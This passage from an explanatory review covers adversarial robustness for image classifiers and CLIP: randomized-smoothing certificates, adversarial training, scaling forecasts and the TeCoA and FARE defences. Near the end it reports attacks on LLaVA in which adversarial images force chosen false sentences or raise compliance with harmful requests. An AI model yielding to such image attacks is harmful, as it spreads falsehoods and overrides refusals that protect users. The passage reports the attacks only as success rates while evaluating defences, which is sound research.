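Replacing CrossMax in a simplified copy of the defence produced one of the largest drops in measured robustness. Perturbations computed on that copy also fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had done more to make adversarial examples hard to find than to remove them. With 100 images, a figure near 11% has a sampling error of about three points, far too small to explain a 50-point fall. The interpretable perturbations were weak evidence of robustness.

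The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report also contained an error. It claimed even lower accuracies, but its code ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output, so after k stages a pixel could have moved by k × 8/255. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that some perturbations had reached 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the report and now save the final images to disk, where they check them with a separate program that has access only to the original images and the defence.

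The two sides still interpret the corrected result differently. Fort stresses that the defence keeps some robustness without adversarial training, and that correctly bounded attacks often change the image in ways people can recognise, so a changed classification may not always be an error. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of their perturbations look meaningful but say others do not, and they consider the original claims overstated.

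### A certificate from random noise

A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. Exact methods determine whether such an example exists, but they have worked only on networks of moderate size. Conservative methods need less computation but sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe. In 2019, neither kind could handle a full-sized ImageNet network.

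Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier from any existing classifier f without analysing the network. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each noisy copy with f and returns the most common answer.

The certificate comes from a bound on how quickly the vote can change. Suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies as "dog", where p is more than half. An attacker's perturbation δ shifts the centre of the noisy copies by the length of δ. Only p is known about f, so the bound must hold for the arrangement of answers that would lose the most "dog" votes.

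That worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Moving the cloud makes points on the far side more likely and points on the near side less likely. The dog votes suffer most if they all lie on the near side, as far back as a share of p allows. Only the position along δ now matters, and it follows a normal curve. Measured in units of σ from the centre of the original cloud, the boundary lies at Φ⁻¹(p). After the attack, the dog share is at least

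$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The dog share stays above half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the certified radius R is 1.0. A perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the dog share to 84% at worst, and one of length 1.0 can reduce it to 50%. If p_A is the share of the leading class and p_B that of the runner-up, the general formula is

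$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

In practice, p is unknown and must be estimated by sampling. If 97,900 of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "dog", the true share is above about 97.76% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is again about 1.0. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the true share is only about 99.993% at the same confidence level, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ with this many samples.

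On hardware of the time, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without certifying it needs far fewer copies of the picture. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the method declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could also try to cause this by pushing the vote towards a tie.

### What an L2 radius guarantees in brightness steps

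Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images because a network trained only on clean ones classifies noisy copies badly. More noise permits larger radii but obscures more of the image. The table shows their ImageNet results at three radii. The last column converts each radius to L-infinity by dividing it by √n, which is 388 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Certified L2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed L-infinity budget |
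|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 1.97/255 |

Later methods have improved on these accuracies, but the conversion in the last column stays the same. A radius of 1.0 covers an attacker who changes any 65,000 of the 150,528 values by one brightness step each, or a single value by almost the full range, but not one who changes every value by one step. Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, that means a σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white.

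Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a wide class of distributions that add independent noise to each value, the largest certifiable radius in an Lp norm with p > 2 shrinks with the number of values d at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}}$$

For L-infinity, the exponent is one half, so the certified radius shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Converting from an L2 radius gives the same rate. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same noise certifies an L-infinity radius one seventh as large. Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best result in a broad family of similar distributions. Uniform noise from an L-infinity box does worse: its certified radius shrinks as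 1/d.

Cohen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. A larger picture of the same scene can tolerate more noise, because each detail covers more pixels and the noise averages out. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels replaces each pixel with 16, so σ can be four times as large for the same visibility. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the L-infinity guarantee stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not make certification harder, but it doesn't make it easier either, and the classifier can tolerate less of the extra noise if it needs the fine detail that the noise hides.

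*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a limit on the certified L2 radius, citing a bound by Wu and colleagues with a factor of 5/√d. For Gaussian noise of fixed σ, the bound stays near 5σ as the dimension d grows, because it multiplies that factor by roughly the length of the noise, which grows as σ√d. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tries to reduce the effect of dimension by first projecting images into a lower-dimensional space, which removes directions that carry little information but that an attacker could use.

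A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is correct. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes that are hard to see but larger than the certified radius. The altered image gets a wrong label and its own certificate. That certificate is valid, because small changes to the altered image would not change its label, but it would mislead a user who took it as a sign that the image was genuine.

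### Applying the certificate to CLIP

Randomized smoothing assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to CLIP with a fixed list of class sentences. An operator could store the embeddings of 100,000 noisy copies of an image and recount the votes for a new class list without rerunning the image encoder.

The method is difficult to apply to CLIP because it requires so much noise. Even the smallest budget common in work on CLIP, 1/255, corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.52 and requires a σ of at least 0.4, or about 100 brightness steps. To name objects correctly despite that noise, CLIP would need either further training on noisy images or a separate network that removes the noise first. The theorem allows both, because f includes every step between the noisy image and the answer.

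For a generative model, the vote also needs a finite set of answers. A question about whether a traffic light means stop or go has two, although taking 100,000 samples would mean running the language model 100,000 times. Free-form descriptions rarely repeat word for word, so the operator would first need a fixed rule for sorting them into classes, and the certificate would cover the class but not the wording.

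## Adversarial training of image classifiers and its limits

Adversarial training, which attacks a network while it is learning and trains it on the attacked images, produces the networks with the highest measured robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences in 2018 and found that adversarial training was the only approach that did not depend on masked gradients.

### The min-max objective

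Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

PGD approximates the maximum inside the brackets, and training lowers the average outside them. On CIFAR-10, one round of training usually goes as follows:

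1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random perturbation within 8/255 to each.
2. Run PGD on the current network, typically for ten steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, treating the perturbations as fixed.
5. Discard the perturbed images and take the next batch.

Fresh attacks are necessary because perturbations made for an earlier version of the network may no longer fool it. Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if δ is the single worst perturbation, the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the ordinary loss at x + δ. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the loss under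 attack fell steadily in their experiments.

Robust training also needs a larger network than standard training does. In experiments on MNIST, the smallest network tested learned to classify clean digits well, but gave every digit the same label when trained against PGD attacks.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure this computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is a single run of the network from image to scores. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. A PGD step takes about two, because its backward pass computes slopes for the image but not for the weights, so ten PGD steps take 20. Their training loop needs one more to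 get the clean scores and six for the final loss and weight update, which brings the total to 27, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

Attacking with fewer steps during training saves most of this computation. RobustBench describes three of its CIFAR-10 entries as focused on fast adversarial training. Their robust accuracies range from 43.21% to 44.83%, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. But Wong, Rice and Kolter, who developed one of the three, found that a network trained against a one-step attack can suddenly lose all its robustness to PGD.

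### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

An image can fail under attack for two reasons. The network may misclassify it even when it is clean, or classify the clean version correctly but change its answer under attack. For the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, these cases make up 6.32% and 19.97% of the test images. TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, has one term for each:

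$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image, and the second rewards giving the same answer everywhere within the budget, even if it is wrong. β sets the balance between the two terms, and Bartoldson and colleagues use 5.

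Suppose two networks classify pictures as dogs or cats. For one dog photograph, network A gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% under attack, while network B gives 75% and 65%. A has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23, and B has a clean loss of 0.29 and a divergence of 0.02. With β = 5, the totals are about 1.24 for A and 0.40 for B, so training favours B, the more stable network. With β = 0.5, they are 0.22 and 0.30, so training favours A, which is more confident on the clean image.

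### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images continues to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. Ordinary training, by contrast, can often continue long after the network fits its training images without harming test accuracy.

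Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-100 (test) (Robust and Natural Accuracy)*, a collection of published results, includes a network whose robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 fell from a peak of 26.8% to 19.38% by the end of training. Its clean accuracy rose from 52.29% to 53.27% over the same period, so tracking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop. The simplest remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the weights from the peak.

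Robust overfitting is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can memorise the correct label for each image and slightly altered versions of it without learning a rule that holds for new images. Researchers therefore use generative models to produce millions more labelled images. RobustBench's entries for one large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, show roughly how much this helps.

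| Additional training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The table is not a controlled experiment because the training methods also differ in other ways. Still, using 50 million images from a better generator was associated with higher accuracy than using 100 million from an older one. With 100 million synthetic images, even the much smaller PreActResNet-18 reached 58.50%, slightly more than the large network achieved without synthetic images.

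Synthetic images can help even when the generator learns from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. This is probably because the classifier rarely or never trains on the same image twice, so it gains little from memorising individual images. The generator also supplies plausible variations that the classifier would otherwise have to infer. If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from better use of the original photographs, which limits how much additional images of the same quality can add.

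Clean and robust accuracy rose together in these entries, so Tsipras and colleagues' model, in which the two conflict even with unlimited data, cannot fully explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. A shortage of data seems to cause part of the drop.

### Where the leaderboards stand

The next table gives each leading network's best known robust accuracy, which can be lower than its AutoAttack score. The figures come from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and from the model collection of Croce and colleagues for ImageNet and the L2 results. These were the leading entries in April and May 2026.

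| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ImageNet figure is higher than the CIFAR-100 figure partly because its perturbation budget is half as large. ImageNet also has far more training images. The top ImageNet network leads the next by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images, so their order means little.

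The ranking depends on which score is used. MeanSparse leads all four lists by AutoAttack score, but on each its best known accuracy is below that of another network. A 2021 network containing a neural ODE, a component that solves a differential equation, scored 71.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Perturbations transferred from the ordinary network it was based on reduced its accuracy to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

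Some entries lose less clean accuracy by combining networks. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary, more accurate one. On CIFAR-100 it has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a best known robust accuracy of 41.80%. Its clean accuracy is nearly eight points higher than the leading network's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. The method works because the robust classifier is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack, so the mixture can give more weight to its confident answers.

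### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computing power could solve the problem of adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. In more than 230 runs, they trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings that produced different image quality. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of real and generated images inside a neural network. An FID of zero means that the statistics match, and their datasets had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

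They then fitted a formula for the loss on the test set:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E depend on image quality. In the main fit, E is about 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical images with an FID of zero.

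The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, ten times as much computation is best used on a network about 3.0 times as large and a dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the worst images, the best split in a separate fit was a network 5.4 times as large and a dataset only 1.9 times as large, because additional poor images help less.

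This advice worked at sizes that researchers can train. According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run then set the current record of 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

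After converting loss to accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so gaining the remaining 17 or so points would take up to a billion times as much computation.

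### How far to trust the forecast

The plateau is a prediction and not, as Zimmerli and colleagues describe it, a measured result, since no trained network has scored above 73.71%.

The forecast extends far beyond the data. By the paper's cost formula, training the largest network in the fit on the largest dataset takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate for human performance is four billion times that. Nobody has trained on synthetic images with an FID of zero either, and converting loss to accuracy adds further error.

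The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a simpler fit, a power law through the lowest loss at each level of computation, with no constant term like E. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, an achievable amount of computation. The main fit puts the minimum loss for the same images at 0.56, however much computation is used. The data favoured a positive E within the main formula, and a third, more complex formula gave a similar minimum. But the measurements cover only a few orders of magnitude of computation, which is not enough to determine which formula holds over the next ten.

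The law also describes only one method, WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and TRADES. A better architecture or training algorithm could change every constant in it. The paper's conclusion that scaling alone is impractical holds even if its estimate is a million times too high, since that would still leave 10²⁴ operations for a dataset of tiny pictures. Its claim that perfect robustness is impossible depends on the floor being real, and the evidence for that is weaker.

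Later results have not contradicted the forecast. In April 2026, nearly two years after the paper appeared, RobustBench still listed no CIFAR-10 network above 73.71% robust accuracy. This is weak confirmation, because the whole list had no entry newer than 2024 and may be receiving fewer submissions.

### Attack images that people also misread

To find out what might cause a plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

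On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than for the clean versions. If they classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the same difficult images correctly, which gives it 85.31% by the same calculation.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, no longer matched their labels. Most of the people and the network misread 39% of these in the same way, as when a horse now looked like another animal. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

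The common summary that a tenth of attack images no longer fit their labels is a little too strong. It comes from the average human error of 9.54%, but the attack did not cause all of those errors. People also misclassified roughly 11% of the clean versions of the 2,629 images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack.

Three participants, all from the research team, are also too few to estimate human accuracy precisely. AutoAttack generated the images to fool a network, so the study did not measure how people would do against perturbations designed to fool people. Even so, every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The result also agrees with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations generated using robust networks change what people see.

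The human score and the predicted plateau are both near 90%, but this may be a coincidence. The distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that an image people misread can still contain enough information to recover its original label. A classifier could therefore score above the human level in principle, but it would have to give answers that few users would want, such as "horse" for a picture in which people see a deer.

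Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that don't change the correct label. Removing invalid images would require people to check the images again for each new network, because AutoAttack perturbs them differently for each one. In preliminary tests, the attacks used during training also produced invalid images, so the network may have learned to give wrong labels to clear pictures.

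### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not what a similar network would achieve without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the difference in clean accuracy for 186 networks on RobustBench, using published accuracies for networks trained without it. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Loss against a matched architecture | Exact matches only | Loss against the best ordinary network |
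|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The matched comparison is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. But about half the matches are substitutes. For instance, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used a smaller WideResNet. The substitutes matter most on CIFAR-100, where the average loss is 3.5 points smaller for the exact matches. Only 10 of the 38 networks have an exact match, and those 10 may not be typical of the rest.

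The averages include weak networks from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much clean accuracy is lost with the best current methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the L-infinity group have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. However, many recent robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images, while the ordinary networks in the comparison were not. An ordinary network trained with the same additional images might be more accurate, in which case the table understates the loss.

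Some of the paper's figure captions conflict with its tables. One caption lists every CIFAR-10 network as below 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the table is 87.49%, which is consistent with RobustBench's list. Bunzel also names MeanSparse networks as the most robust in all four groups, based on their AutoAttack scores rather than the corrected ones. This hardly affects the average losses, which depend only on clean accuracy.

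### Norms, budgets and changes outside the training

Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations within one budget, measured in one norm. Even complete robustness under one norm guarantees only limited robustness under another. A perturbation's largest single change is never greater than its L2 length, so a CIFAR-10 network that withstood every L-infinity perturbation up to 8/255 would also withstand every L2 perturbation up to length 0.031, a sixteenth of the standard L2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, complete robustness up to an L2 length of 0.5 guarantees robustness to L-infinity perturbations only up to 2.3/255.

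Any robustness beyond these limits has to come from what the network has learned. Dong, Fu and colleagues' comparison suggests that some of this robustness carries over from L-infinity to L2 attacks, but none remained once the perturbation budget was large enough. Training with a larger budget helps only up to a point, because more of the attacked images would no longer match their labels.

Adversarial training protects unevenly against natural changes to images. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three networks trained against L-infinity attacks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. One explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark (low spatial frequencies), which fog washes out.

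Adversarial training can improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a wider set of corruptions, including noise, blur and compression. A WideResNet-70-16 trained against L-infinity attacks averaged 82.82% accuracy, and one trained against L2 attacks averaged 88.23%. An ordinary network averaged 73.46%, but it was smaller and trained without the additional data the other two used. Other methods can be more effective. The best network designed for corruptions reached 92.78%, and a small network trained only with added Gaussian noise reached 85.04%.

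The benefit disappears in a similar comparison on ImageNet. An L-infinity-trained WideResNet-50-2 classified 36.09% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Both kept slightly more than half of their clean accuracy, so the adversarially trained network did worse mainly because its clean accuracy was lower.

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models on image changes even further removed from norm-bounded perturbations. The largest version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, was the most robust, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%. Versions of SigLIP, trained on about 155 times as much data, came close but did no better. The researchers attribute this partly to DINOv2's more carefully selected training images. Models trained on larger datasets also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59, so simple trends cannot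 fully separate the effects of dataset size and model size. These results do not show that more or better clean data would protect a network against PGD, and undefended CLIP has almost no such protection despite its large training set.

The same researchers also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures, half of them partly covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks in new colours. Six people who classified masked pictures from ten distinct classes were right more than 93% of the time at every level of opacity.

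## Defending CLIP while keeping zero-shot recognition

The networks on RobustBench are tested on the same classes they were trained on. CLIP's users write their own class lists, so a defence trained on ImageNet also has to work on aircraft models, flowers and satellite photographs. It also should not change CLIP's answers on clean images, since people use CLIP because it recognises a broad range of things without further training. Researchers therefore measure zero-shot robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack on datasets not used to train the defence.

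Most researchers defend CLIP by briefly fine-tuning the image encoder of the pre-trained model. Repeating all of CLIP's pre-training on attacked images would be the most direct solution, but adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation, as Wang, Xie and colleagues note in *Double Visual Defense* (2025).

### TeCoA: holding attacked images near the right sentence

Standard adversarial training would add a new last layer to CLIP's image encoder and train both on attacked images. The training loss measures how well the model separates the training classes, but not whether the encoder places an image near the sentence that describes it. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for CLIP, says this training destroys zero-shot recognition because it breaks the link between images and text.

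Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, put the sentences back into the loss. Their method, TeCoA, is short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. With f as the image encoder, g as the frozen text encoder, t_k as the sentence for class k and s as CLIP's learned factor, it solves

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{\exp\big(s\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_y))\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(s\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_k))\big)}\right]$$

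This is the min-max objective of adversarial training with CLIP's zero-shot loss. Mao and colleagues report that robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns a few extra inputs for the encoder without changing its weights. Fine-tuning the encoder did better than prompt tuning when the loss used text, but worse when it did not.

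But TeCoA's loss contains only the training classes. ImageNet has one class for airliners, so the method pulls every attacked airliner towards the same sentence, and no term keeps a Boeing 737 apart from an Airbus A320. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested a large CLIP encoder fine-tuned with TeCoA at 4/255. Its clean accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet but fell from 31.8% to 11.8% on aircraft models and from 77.9% to 37.9% on car models.

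Cosine similarity also does not depend on the length of the embedding vectors. If fine-tuning tripled every number in an embedding, TeCoA's loss would stay the same. But a language model that receives the embedding without normalization would get inputs three times as large as those it was trained on.

### FARE: holding attacked images near their old embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues avoid both problems by dropping the labels and the text. Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains f to reduce

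$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The maximum is almost the untargeted embedding attack described earlier, except that it measures distance from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

A small loss keeps the new encoder's clean embedding close to the old one, because the attacker may choose δ = 0. It also limits how far an attack can move the embedding. If the loss is d², the clean and attacked embeddings both lie within d of f₀(x), so no attack within the budget can move the embedding by more than 2d.

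Staying near the old embedding preserves the similarity to every possible sentence, including ones for classes that nobody has thought of yet. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that for any text t,

$$\big|\cos(f(x), g(t)) - \cos(f_0(x), g(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|f(x)\|_2,\, \|f_0(x)\|_2\big)}$$

The photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the dog sentence and 0.25 to the cat sentence. If the longer of the two embeddings has length 10 and fine-tuning moves the embedding by 0.07, no similarity changes by more than 0.014. In the worst case, the similarities become 0.266 for dog and 0.264 for cat, so the answer is still "dog". A move of 0.2 could change the answer. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also covers the attacked embedding f(x + δ).

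Training makes the loss small on ImageNet pictures, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be small on other kinds. On EuroSAT's satellite photographs, FARE at 4/255 reduced clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, lower than TeCoA's 22.5%.

Both methods take little compute. In these experiments, fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images, with ten PGD steps per image. CLIP's pre-training used 12.8 billion images. Even with the attacks included, fine-tuning took about 0.2% as much compute as pre-training.

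On average over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, the original encoder had a clean accuracy of 73.1% and a robust accuracy of zero at 4/255. With fine-tuning at that budget, FARE reached 61.1% clean and 32.4% robust accuracy, and TeCoA reached 54.2% and 31.9%. FARE's main advantage is its clean accuracy, which is about seven points higher. Its small lead in robust accuracy comes mostly from PCAM, a dataset with two classes of microscope image. The FARE encoder scored almost exactly 50% on PCAM with and without an attack, as a model would if it gave every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the robust averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

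When fine-tuned at 2/255, FARE classified 67.0% of clean images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell to 20.5%, compared with 27.0% for TeCoA trained the same way.

### Putting a robust encoder into a language model

The developers of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo trained the parts that connect images to language on the output of the original CLIP encoder. Those parts can work without retraining if a new encoder gives nearly the same output for clean images. FARE's loss is designed to keep the output close to the original and, unlike TeCoA's, also constrains the embedding's length. But it applies only to the single embedding that CLIP compares with text, whereas LLaVA uses one embedding per patch, so only an experiment could show whether replacing the encoder works.

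Schlarmann and colleagues changed only the encoder. On clean COCO images, LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, and to 88.3 with TeCoA's. Under attack at 4/255, the original model scored 3.1, FARE 40.9 and TeCoA 35.3, so both defended models still lost more than half their clean score. The defended models also reported nonexistent objects more often than the original did. On a test of such errors, where higher scores mean fewer mistakes, the original model scored 84.5, FARE 76.3 and TeCoA 72.2.

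The same researchers tried to force LLaVA to output one of six chosen sentences, such as a false claim about vaccines, using 10,000 attack steps on each of 25 images per sentence. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded all 150 times, even at a budget of 2/255. With either encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, it never succeeded at budgets up to 4/255. An attack counted as successful only if LLaVA output the exact sentence, so a failed attack does not mean that LLaVA's answer was correct. The attack was much less successful against LLaVA when it ran for only 500 steps.

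Protection against attacks that force the model to output a chosen sentence weakens at larger perturbation budgets. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ten images per sentence and 5,000 steps. At 16/255, the attack succeeded 65% of the time with the FARE encoder and 26.7% of the time with the TeCoA encoder. They suspect that TeCoA's rate is lower partly because LLaVA relies less on the image with that encoder, since its captions with TeCoA were also the least accurate under weaker attacks.

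Transferred perturbations did little harm to LLaVA with the FARE encoder. Images attacked on OpenFlamingo with the original encoder cut the ordinary LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, but the FARE version scored 108.8 on them. Attacks built on a different encoder are the easiest for a defender to withstand, as Mądry and colleagues' comparison of surrogates showed. Schlarmann and colleagues have published the FARE weights, so an attacker can target the defended encoder directly, and the white-box score of 40.9 is the safer guide to the model's robustness.

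A robust encoder may also make it harder for an image to override a model's refusals. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when it used the original encoder and 13 when it used FARE's. An adversarial image raised these numbers to 24 and 15 at 16/255, and to 36 and 23 at 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because it used one existing attack and a stronger one might succeed more often.

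### Adversarial training from the start

Wang and colleagues suspected that brief fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet, so they trained a new CLIP on attacked images throughout. Their model, ΔCLIP, learns from image-text pairs instead of class labels. For a batch of N pairs, let a_ij be the scaled similarity between attacked image i and text j. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{a_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{a_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{a_{ji}}}\right]$$

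The first term measures how well the model picks out the text that belongs to image i, and the second measures how well it picks out the image that belongs to text i. The attacker changes the images to make both matches fail, and training adjusts the image encoder to restore them. The text encoder was trained earlier on clean data and stays frozen.

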